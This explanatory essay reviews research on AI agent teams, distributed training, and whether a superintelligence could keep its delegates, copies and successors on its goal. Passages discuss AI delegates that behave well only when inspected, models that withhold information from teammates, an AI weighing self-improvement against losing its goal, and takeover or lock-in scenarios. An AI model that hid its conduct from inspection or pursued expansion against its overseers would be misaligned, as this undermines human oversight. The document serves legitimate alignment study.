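In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. In the simplest team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three designs, they reported to a lead agent, debated as equals, or did both. The table shows average success rates.

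| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. Crafting is harder to divide, since each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The small differences in the software and command-line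 rows may be noise, since Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each.

Coordination also left each agent less of the computation budget for its own part of the job. Depending on their design, teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

Teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the office tasks were an exception. In the version of the study published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle. The pattern may be partly because a better single agent leaves less room for a team to improve on it, while the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

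Teams seem to do much better when they can use more computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents, which search the web at the same time. This team outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

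Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many. On a public web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage therefore probably came from extra computation, and dividing the work was a convenient way to use it. Anthropic also says that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on separately, and that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between agents.

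Agents can sometimes work well as a team even when their tasks depend on each other. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes agents that planned routes for robots on a shared floor. Each agent revised the routes of its own robots while treating all the other routes as fixed. Three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of one agent that controlled all the robots. On a larger task, six agents typically searched about twice as fast as one, though the team used more computation in total.

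### Two agents in one codebase

Programming is a harder test of coordination, because two changes that work separately can break each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks that each ask for two new features in the same program. Each of two agents saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but they could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, and the pair passed only if both features worked.

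Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. According to CooperBench's documentation, these messages used up to 20% of the agents' budget.

A follow-up in May 2026 with the newer GPT-5.5 found a much smaller loss from pairing agents. CooperBench (2026) reports that one agent passed 56% of the tasks, while two agents that could fetch each other's code passed 51%. Making one agent the leader and giving the pair a shared task list and shared notes raised their success rate to 61%. The notes mattered most, since removing them cut the success rate from 62% to 33% on a sample of about 50 tasks.

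Despite the gain, the led pair was slower than the single agent. It typically took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds, because the leader spent more than two minutes combining the work after its partner had finished. CooperBench did not record how much computation each arrangement used. The follow-up changed both the agents' tools and the model, so it can't show how much of the improvement since January came from a more capable model.

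### How teams fail

Khatua and colleagues found agents that ignored direct questions, sent warnings too late or promised changes they never made. CooperBench's documentation attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about what the partner was doing, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In the May follow-up, most failed pairs produced combined code that would not run. Sharing code also created a new problem, because in about a third of the pairs without a leader, both agents ended up with identical code, which could mean they had kept one feature and lost the other.

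Anthropic's early research agents had similar trouble dividing work. Given a vague instruction to study the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Some early teams created 50 subagents for a simple question. More detailed instructions helped, including rules for how many subagents to use.

Discussion does not reliably correct such mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to coding. Failing to correct an error or settle a disagreement mattered more than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems began when the agents first saw one another's answers, and an agent with the right answer sometimes deferred to a majority that was wrong.

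Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems for running agent teams and sorted their failures into 14 types, such as repeating finished steps. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of these types can occur only when agents share a process. It adds others that arise only when agents hold private information or act for different people. Delegates in different places will always hold some private information, so the added types are more relevant to an agent spread across space.

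### From eight agents to 128

Adding agents to a team often improves performance at first and then reduces it. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this pattern in teams built from copies of one model, and the best team size depended on the task. On logic problems, even the first added agents made performance worse. The accuracy of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27% when the team grew from one agent to eight.

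Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *N* agents each estimate a number and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more general way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. It allows for teams that reach a hard ceiling and for teams that keep gaining as they grow.

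Agents also have more to read as the team grows. If every agent reads every other agent's work, two agents need two readings per round, 16 need 240 and 128 need more than 16,000. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* by using a shared, searchable store of short messages. An agent posts a message when it finishes a piece of work and cites the earlier messages it used. A search favours messages that other agents have cited often, and it returns only a few results, so the amount an agent reads doesn't depend on the size of the team.

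They tested the store with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In the contradiction task, agents had to find 20 planted inconsistencies in a large collection of software manuals.

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 38% | 65% | Not tested |
| Computer-checked proofs | 24% | 56% | Just under 60% |
| Finding contradictions | 4% | 29% | 51% |

On the contradiction task, a system in which all the agents read one another's work never scored above 7%, and neither did one with a single shared record. On web research, increasing a debating team from two agents to 16 raised its token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, but its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

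Some of the store's benefit came from better note-taking. Four agents answered 38% of the web research questions without a store, 47% when each had a store that only it could read, and 55% with a shared store. Reading one another's work therefore accounted for about half of the gain.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the hard limit Kim and colleagues warned of, beyond three or four agents, came from a fixed budget and from making agents read too much. Kim and colleagues' formula, fitted to teams that exchanged messages in more conventional ways, implies that eight agents take about 15 times as many turns in total as one. In Qi and colleagues' study, eight agents took only 5.4 times as many on web research, though the tasks and models differed. Qi and colleagues mostly compared their teams with other teams, and did not show that 128 agents do better than one agent that works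 128 times as long.

The store also made teams less vulnerable to losing members, which would help when delegates are sometimes out of contact. When each agent missed four steps out of five at random, eight agents still solved 22% of the proof problems, compared with 2% for one agent. A rival system that sent everything through one coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed only one step in five.

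### Training one model at several sites

Developers can also split the training of a single AI model across distant sites. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In ordinary training, groups of processors combine their results after every step, which requires fast connections between them.

A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes these exchanges much rarer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes how it works:

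1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site *i* trains its copy alone for *H* steps on its own data and ends with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each site sends the others the change it made, θᵢ − θ.
4. The sites average these changes, use the average to update θ, and start again from the new θ.

If *H* is 100, the sites exchange results once for every 100 exchanges in ordinary training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) cuts the traffic further by sending only some of the parameters at a time and rounding each change to four bits. The sites also keep training while the data travel. Together these changes gave results similar to ordinary training with 1/400 of the bandwidth.

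The main drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. A larger *H* reduces communication but gives the copies longer to diverge, which can make their average less useful. Every site also needs enough hardware to train a complete copy of the model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) says that the method has matched ordinary training with up to eight copies and can tolerate delays of several seconds. That would cover the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon, if the link had enough bandwidth. The paper also says that researchers have mostly compared the loss and rarely checked how well the models perform on later tasks.

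According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the method works better as models get larger and can cope with sites that drop out or hold different kinds of data. In some settings it beats ordinary training. But when Epoch AI reviewed models that companies had trained over the public internet, the largest had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Companies that own several data centres have gone further. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, although it is unclear how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

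Training is easier to spread than most goal-directed computation because all sites work to reduce the same number, the loss. Each site can calculate it on its own data without communicating with the others. The sites' contributions are lists of numbers, which can be usefully averaged if the copies of the model haven't drifted too far apart, and averaging cancels some of their random errors. A slightly late update is usually still useful because the training data don't change in the meantime.

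Open-ended actions are much harder to combine. Nobody can average two edits to a program, and if two delegates promise the same warehouse to different customers, averaging the promises won't satisfy both. Each delegate's action changes the situation the others face, and it may be impossible to score an action until the whole job is done. Planning routes for several robots is an intermediate case, because the routes affect one another but a computer can score any proposed set of routes before a robot moves.

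### Would better agents coordinate better?

More capable agents should write fewer broken edits and send clearer messages, so they will probably avoid many of the failures in these experiments. But an agent that works well alone may still cooperate poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes tests in which agents had instructions to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing from it. Small rewards for sharing improved their cooperation, so this failure looks correctable.

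*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that generally competent agents can coordinate poorly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 17.5% for coordination at the hardest setting, about the same as much simpler agents that had practised for a billion steps.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI teams. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which found that many separately running AI agents had organised days of work around a shared goal without being told to.

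Copies of one model may also be able to coordinate without discussing a problem, because they reason alike. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested this with agents that had to divide up a set of goals. When two or more wanted the same goal, each decided separately which of them should have it. For five of the seven models, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. Teams using the best model finished in 13.7 steps on average, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment and 16.1 for a simple greedy rule. Delegates that can't wait for a message could coordinate this way, but only if they know enough about one another's situation. With the two valves and their alarms, even perfect copies would fail a quarter of the time, because neither knows what the other has heard.

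These experiments are weak evidence about the effects of distance, because the agents could usually exchange messages almost at once, and in most of the tasks a single agent could have done the whole job. An agent on Earth that needs a quick decision on Mars cannot make it from Earth in time, so even a rather clumsy delegate on Mars may do better than a late instruction.

Researchers could test the effect of distance more directly by giving successive generations of models the same divided task while varying the message delay and how much each agent can see. If better models eliminated the team's disadvantage when messages were instant but not when they were delayed, the remaining disadvantage would be due to separation rather than the agents' lack of skill.

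## Can an agent keep its delegates, copies and successors on its goal?

A clumsy delegate may be better than none, but only while it wants what the agent wants. If a delegate picks up a different goal, being good at its job makes it more of a threat. Soto's post, *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult*, asks what this means for how powerful a superintelligence can become. The argument goes roughly like this:

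1. Some of the most powerful things a superintelligence might do, such as controlling people by making their neurons fire, require detailed and constantly updated knowledge of particular places.
2. One agent can't gather and process all that knowledge by itself.
3. It must therefore build other systems that hold local knowledge and make local decisions.
4. For tasks as complicated as manipulating people, those systems have to be capable agents too.
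5. The superintelligence must then keep them on its goal, so it has an alignment problem of its own.

If people can solve the alignment problem, they can give the first superintelligence goals they approve of. If the problem is too hard for people but not for the superintelligence, they lose control of a machine that can fill the world with loyal delegates. If neither people nor the superintelligence can solve it, people still lose control, but the machine's power is limited because it can't safely create capable delegates. Soto concludes that if people are going to fail at alignment, they should hope it is impossible.

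Soto admits that the core of this may be a truism, since any extra ability obviously makes an uncontrolled machine more dangerous. The more interesting claim is that alignment is an unusually valuable ability, because so many others depend on delegation.

The fourth step is the weakest. If alignment is impossible, a superintelligence loses only the plans that need good judgement in many places at once. It could often keep the difficult decisions at the centre and use simple machines elsewhere, as NASA does with its Mars rovers. It could also grow without creating new minds, by adding hardware, building faster chips or rewriting its programs in ways that provably leave their output unchanged.

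Vendrov asked in a comment whether the argument required alignment to be all or nothing. He suggested that a spectrum of techniques was more realistic, with better ones making it safe to delegate to more powerful systems. Soto agreed and described two thresholds, the most complex system that people can align and the most complex system that a superintelligence can align. The danger to people jumps if the first human-level AI is slightly above their threshold, because social and political pressure will lead them to build it anyway. A superintelligence under no such pressure would stop at its own threshold, so its power would rise smoothly as that threshold rose. This seems right for a superintelligence without rivals, but one in a race with others might also build delegates that it couldn't fully trust.

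Soto also warns against taking much comfort from a cap, since a less capable unaligned superintelligence is "already bad enough".

### Copies, tools and successors

How hard it is to keep a delegate on the agent's goal depends on the kind of delegate. An exact copy starts with that goal, so the agent only has to worry about later changes. A simple tool, such as an autopilot, barely has goals, and its maker can test it thoroughly, but it may fail when something unexpected happens. A successor more intelligent than the agent would be the most useful delegate and the hardest to check, because the agent can't foresee everything it will do.

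*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats keeping delegates, copies and successors on an agent's goal as one problem, called robust delegation, which also covers the agent's own future self. An agent that learns for many years may become much smarter and end up with different priorities. To the present agent, that later self is just another part of the environment. An agent that stays in one place and builds nothing therefore doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

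### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. They wanted the agent to be able to approve a very similar successor, which could approve another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor.

Suppose the agent and its successor reason from the same set of axioms, *T*. The agent knows that the successor will act only when *T* proves that the action is good. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude that those actions really will be good. It therefore has to establish, using *T*, that whatever *T* proves is true.

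A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules this out. For any statement φ, *T* can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if *T* can already prove φ. To see why, suppose that *T* does prove this about some φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself and amounts to "if *L* is provable, then φ is true". The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. *T* can check proofs, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Together with *L* itself, this proves φ. So if *L* is provable, φ is provable.
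2. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ is true. So if *L* is provable, φ is true.
3. That is exactly what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. *L* is therefore provable, and by step 2, φ is true.

Since φ could be any statement, an agent that trusted all its own proofs in advance could prove that 1 equals 2, or that every action is safe. The agent could avoid this problem by checking each of the successor's actions itself, but it would then gain little from the successor's intelligence.

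An agent can also avoid the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms. If the agent adds to *T* the assumption that *T* is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses only *T*. But each generation uses up one such assumption, so an agent that starts with a hundred can have only a hundred generations, and later generations can prove less than earlier ones.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but didn't consider them realistic designs for a mind. An agent using one of them would believe that standard set theory contradicts itself. Some fixes led to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that only has to press a button once can prove each day that its future self will press it, and so never presses it. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the open problems, reports that researchers can now solve both problems at once, though it isn't clear what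 else a satisfactory solution would need. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that don't.

Real agents seldom insist on proof. People trust surgeons and bridges from experience, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some first positive results for such agents in *Understanding Trust* (2025). If the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every future decision in advance isn't really trusting anyone. They also proved a version for an agent that makes one decision at a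 time, but it requires the agent to assume that its decisions fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Löb's theorem therefore limits an agent's certainty about its successor more than its ability to delegate. A superintelligence could still create a successor that was very likely to be loyal, if it could estimate how likely that was. Nobody yet has a good theory of how an agent could estimate this for a mind more intelligent than its own.

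### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

An AI might decide not to build a successor if it can't be sure the successor will keep its goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AI systems threaten the systems that create them for the same reasons they threaten people.

Salib gives the example of an AI that was rewarded during training for making paper clips. Because it always made them by bending metal, it came to care about bending metal. It now uses the same reward to train a better successor, which discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' standard, but the first AI sees it as a powerful rival that will take its metal.

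This kind of error, in which an AI learns a goal that only correlated with the intended one, also happens in practice. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were always scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

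An AI may not be able to avoid the problem by copying its own goal directly into the successor. Salib argues that it may be able to find and copy the formula its developers used to reward it, but that the goals it actually learned are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can currently interpret.

Whether an AI holds off on improving itself will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. It will wait if it recognises the risk before it can align its successors, but if it can align them first, it never has a reason to pause. Salib thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, and therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at around the human level, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems. It might not be, because their developers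 can train better models without asking them.

In contrast, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

The two positions are easier to compare with a simple calculation. Suppose a loyal successor would achieve *g* times as much of the agent's goal as the agent could achieve alone, and a disloyal one would achieve none of it. If the probability of loyalty is *p*, building the successor raises the expected result when

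*p* > 1/*g*

A 10% chance of loyalty is enough to justify creating a successor ten times as effective. But an agent that already expects to achieve 99% of everything it could want can improve by only about 1%, so it should demand 99% confidence that its successor will be loyal. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that is secure and successful. An agent that expects people to shut it down next month has little to lose, and might reasonably gamble on a successor it hardly trusts.

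An AI could also improve in safer ways, such as using faster processors, gathering more knowledge or building narrow tools, and then apply its new abilities to the alignment problem before trying anything riskier. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but notes that a mind running at enormous speed would face very different circumstances and might develop new priorities. Building chip factories would also give people more chance to notice what the AI was doing. These replies make a permanent refusal to self-improve unlikely, though a delay still seems plausible.

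### What each layer loses

An agent with billions of delegates would probably have some of them supervise others. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled what this does to a company. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every layer, the fraction that survives *n* layers is

αⁿ

If each layer passes on 90% of what the layer above intended, seven layers pass on only about 48%. Small improvements at each layer make a large difference to the total.

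| Share passed on by each layer | After 7 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 35% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

If every delegate supervises ten others, ten layers are enough for ten billion delegates at the bottom. A superintelligence that could supervise a hundred delegates as easily as ten would need only five layers. Even if each layer preserved only 90% of the intent passed to it, 59% of the original intent would reach the bottom.

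Control loss limits an organisation's growth only when its workers cost something. In the 90% case, an extra layer gives the agent ten times as many workers, each doing a tenth less of what the agent wants, so the useful work still increases ninefold. But suppose each worker costs half of what a perfectly controlled worker would produce. With six layers, each worker produces 53% of what a perfectly controlled one would, which just covers the cost. With seven, each produces 48%, and the organisation loses money.

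In the model, the lost effort is merely wasted. If delegates instead used it to pursue a goal of their own, the damage could be much greater.

Some of the loss is avoidable. In 1978 the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the number of layers of supervision may limit a firm's size if workers can tell when they are being checked, but not if they can't. An AI delegate that could recognise inspections could behave well only during inspections, so a superintelligence would have to make them hard to detect.

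*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used a version of Williamson's model to simulate hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels and compare remedies, including mentoring and a dual hierarchy. Duplication can greatly reduce the loss. If two supervisors each independently fail to convey 10% of what the top intended, a subordinate who hears from both misses only 1% of it. Seven layers with this duplication would pass on 93% of the original intent instead of 48%.

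A digital agent can also send the same signed message to every delegate, so that no layer can change the wording. This was hardly practical for a large company in 1967. Delegates can still interpret the wording differently, and a short instruction such as "protect the harbour" leaves much open to interpretation.

### Copying a goal without errors

Delegates that are copies of the agent start with its goal and its way of interpreting instructions. The agent then has to make sure the copies are accurate.

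Suppose a billion bits specify the agent's goal, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being copied wrong. The first copy will contain about 1,000 errors. If each later copy is made from the one before and nothing corrects the errors, they will slowly accumulate, by about 1,000 per copy.

Suppose the agent makes three copies and takes a majority vote on every bit. A bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have it wrong. There are three ways to choose two bad copies, so if each copy has an error rate of *e*, the probability is about 3*e*². When *e* is one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and the expected number of errors over a billion bits is about 0.003.

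| Copies compared | Expected errors in a billion bits | Generations until the first error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.003 | About 330 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | About 100 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes errors hundreds of thousands of times rarer, so the error rate falls exponentially while the resources needed grow only in proportion to the number of copies. This is roughly the reverse of chaos, where the starting error must shrink exponentially as the forecast gets longer.

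The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. They wouldn't be if a burst of radiation hit all three copies, and voting doesn't help if the original contained a mistake or an enemy altered every copy. Storing the copies far apart and comparing short digital fingerprints of them would reduce these risks. Random copying errors are therefore a poor reason to expect an advanced agent's goal to change.

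### Same code, different experience

Two delegates with identical code can come to behave differently, because a learning agent's behavior also depends on its experience. If two copies of a trading agent go to different ports, one may meet honest merchants and learn to offer credit, while the other meets swindlers and learns to demand payment in advance. Their beliefs now differ, but they still have the same goal of making a profit for their owner, and they would probably agree if they could share what they had learned.

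Learning may change an AI's goals as well as its beliefs. If both are spread over the same parameters, as seems to be the case in today's neural networks, an update that teaches the AI about swindlers may also make it care a little less about honest customers. If the learning process is chaotic, tiny differences in experience could eventually produce large differences in character. Error correction can't prevent this, because it protects the copies from accidental changes, and these changes come from the learning process working normally.

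Copies can also be rivals from the start. Salib points out that developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so it may learn a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend". A copy's goal has the same wording, but "I" now refers to the copy, so the original and the copy each have a reason to take the other's metal. Salib also notes that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that don't match their members' goals.

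An agent could limit drift by having each copy shut down after finishing a task, and by forbidding copies to make copies. The agent would then lose whatever each copy had learned, unless the copy wrote it down. The agent could also keep a frozen version of itself at each site to review the active delegates' work. But a reviewer that never learns may eventually fail to understand what it is reviewing, and a delegate that had become much smarter might be able to deceive it.

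Goal drift accumulates faster when the changes all push the same way than when they are random. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of experience moves a delegate's goal 0.1% of the way to a completely different goal. If the changes are random, they partly cancel, and the total drift grows with the square root of time. If they all push the same way, it grows in proportion to time.

| Time without correction | Random changes | Changes in one direction |
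|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 100% |
| 100,000 years | 32% | Complete after 1,000 years |

Steady pressure is therefore a much greater danger than random change. It could come from rewards that favour one kind of behaviour, or from competition in which delegates that put their own growth first gain more resources.

### Orders that take a thousand years

On Earth, an agent could inspect its delegates often and replace any whose goals had changed. But if a delegate a thousand light years away changed its goal, the agent could not find out for a thousand years, and its response would take at least another thousand to arrive. An order would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the wait would seem far longer to a delegate that thought quickly.

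The agent would also find it hard to tell goal drift from good judgement. A report that a colony had abandoned its plan could mean that its goal had changed, or that it had discovered an unexpected danger. Colonies would know things that the centre could not learn in time, and they might specialise in different ways to suit their surroundings. Even loyal colonies would therefore act quite independently.

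They could still coordinate in some ways. Before leaving, they could agree on which stars each would settle and what each would do in various circumstances. They could schedule any change to the shared rules far enough ahead for everyone to hear of it first, which would take about 100,000 years in the Milky Way. Colonies that used the same reasoning on the same old information could also work out what the others had probably decided.

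People disagree about whether such a civilisation could keep its goals for that long. Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, an outcome known as lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel in support.

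Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that human institutions lose their original purposes largely because people die and their successors reinterpret what they left behind. AI would remove this cause. Error correction could preserve a detailed description of a set of values almost perfectly. An institution could also store whole minds that understood those values, and run new copies whenever it needed to decide how the values applied to a new situation. They conclude that AI systems could, with high probability, keep pursuing almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

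This answers much of the worry about distance. A delegate that carries its own reference minds doesn't have to wait for the centre to correct it. Even a colony at the far end of the galaxy could then be corrected every week, so the figures in the table would apply to a week's drift rather than a thousand years of it.

But Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen, and their argument depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the values their makers intended. If an agent could not align its delegates in the first place, perfect error correction would only preserve the wrong goal. A reference mind also has to judge situations it never imagined. Two fresh copies of it could hear evidence from different colonies and reach opposite but reasonable verdicts.

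Competition between colonies might also undo lock-in. Among many thousands of colonies, a few might fail to correct themselves, and any that came to value expansion for its own sake would tend to claim more of the empty stars. A loyal civilisation could guard against this by expanding at close to the speed of light, which would make it hard for a rival to overtake it. It could also have colonies inspect their neighbours. A colony ten light years from its neighbour could detect a change and respond in about 20 years instead of thousands. However, if the changed colony thought quickly, it could prepare a strong defence in that time.

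The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away so fast that signals sent now will never reach most of them. If the agent sent delegates to the more distant galaxies still within reach, it would eventually lose contact with them permanently.

An agent might still choose to send delegates that could drift from its goal. If it sent them to a thousand empty stars and half of the delegates drifted, it would still have 500 more stars being used for its goal than if it had stayed at home. The gamble would look much worse if the delegates that drifted were likely to come back and attack. That depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier across several light years, which nobody knows.

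## Would these limits stop a superintelligence from outperforming humanity?

Chaos and the speed of light constrain people too, and a superintelligence could outperform people without reaching either limit. The limits would keep people competitive only if people were already close to them, or if the remaining room for improvement made little difference to who wins.

### The case that extra intelligence stops paying

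Monica Anderson in 2010 and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence in 2016 argued that the world is too unpredictable for very high intelligence to be much use. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) summarises their case: past a certain point, more intelligence brings only limited benefit, because an agent would need exponentially more resources to evaluate everything that might happen.

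Lawrence described two problems that make each other worse. Simulating the world exactly takes exponentially more computation the further ahead the simulation runs, so forecasters have to use simplified models. But every simplification introduces an error, and the errors accumulate until the forecast is too vague to guide a decision.

Even without chaos, the growth in the number of possible futures is a serious obstacle to planning. If ten different things could happen at each step of a plan, there are 100,000 possible futures after five steps and 10 billion after ten. A machine that could examine a million times as many futures as a person would see only six steps further ahead.

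None of this shows how close human intelligence is to the limit. Lawrence expected the limit to be far above the human level. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, saw no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to any such limit, but also little reason to suppose the limit is far beyond us.

### What experts do instead of calculating

Sotala replied to Anderson and Lawrence with research on human expertise. Experienced firefighters seldom compare every option, because they usually recognise the kind of fire they are facing and know at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, they briefly imagine how an action would play out, such as how a rescue harness would pull on an injured person. Novices try to reason through the possibilities and often do badly. Much of an expert's skill therefore lies in knowing which possibilities to ignore, and an AI with the same skill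 would not need to examine all 10 billion futures.

People develop this skill only in fields that are regular enough to learn from and where they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did not. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later pointed out that a field can be very uncertain and still reward skill. In poker and warfare, nobody can be sure of winning, but the best moves reliably improve the odds.

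Sotala then argues that human experts work under limits that an AI need not share. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change as it left socialism. The main error was in unemployment, which rose more slowly than predicted because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. An AI might track thousands of factors and could add the government's caution to its next model.

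Forecasting tournaments suggest that even modestly better methods can considerably extend how far ahead people can forecast. In one tournament, superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as the other participants were 100 days ahead. If chaos had set the other participants' limit, tripling their range would have required far better information. By the horizon formula, a forecaster whose starting error was a tenth of the tolerable error would have had to reduce that starting error a hundredfold. The superforecasters had no such advantage, so a lack of skill probably limited the others.

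This only shows that it was possible to forecast better than ordinary forecasters. AI systems have since roughly matched superforecasters without clearly surpassing them, so there is still no direct evidence that it is possible to forecast much better than the best people.

Sotala argues more generally that it would be an odd coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful at just the level where biological constraints stopped it from increasing. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and none of them has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be.

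At least within the human range, greater intelligence continues to bring benefits even at the highest levels. Sotala cites a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people that compared outcomes among those in the top 1%.

| Outcome | General population | Lowest quarter of the top 1% | Highest quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a doctorate | 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Earned a patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
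| Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Not given | 0.4% | 3% |

Among people selected as one in 10,000, 19% had a patent. But people earn doctorates and patents for work that others can judge fairly soon after it is finished, so the figures are much weaker evidence about long-term strategy.

### Chief executives in Sweden

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it will gain a similar advantage in running companies and countries, because they think achieving long-term goals depends mostly on rules of thumb.

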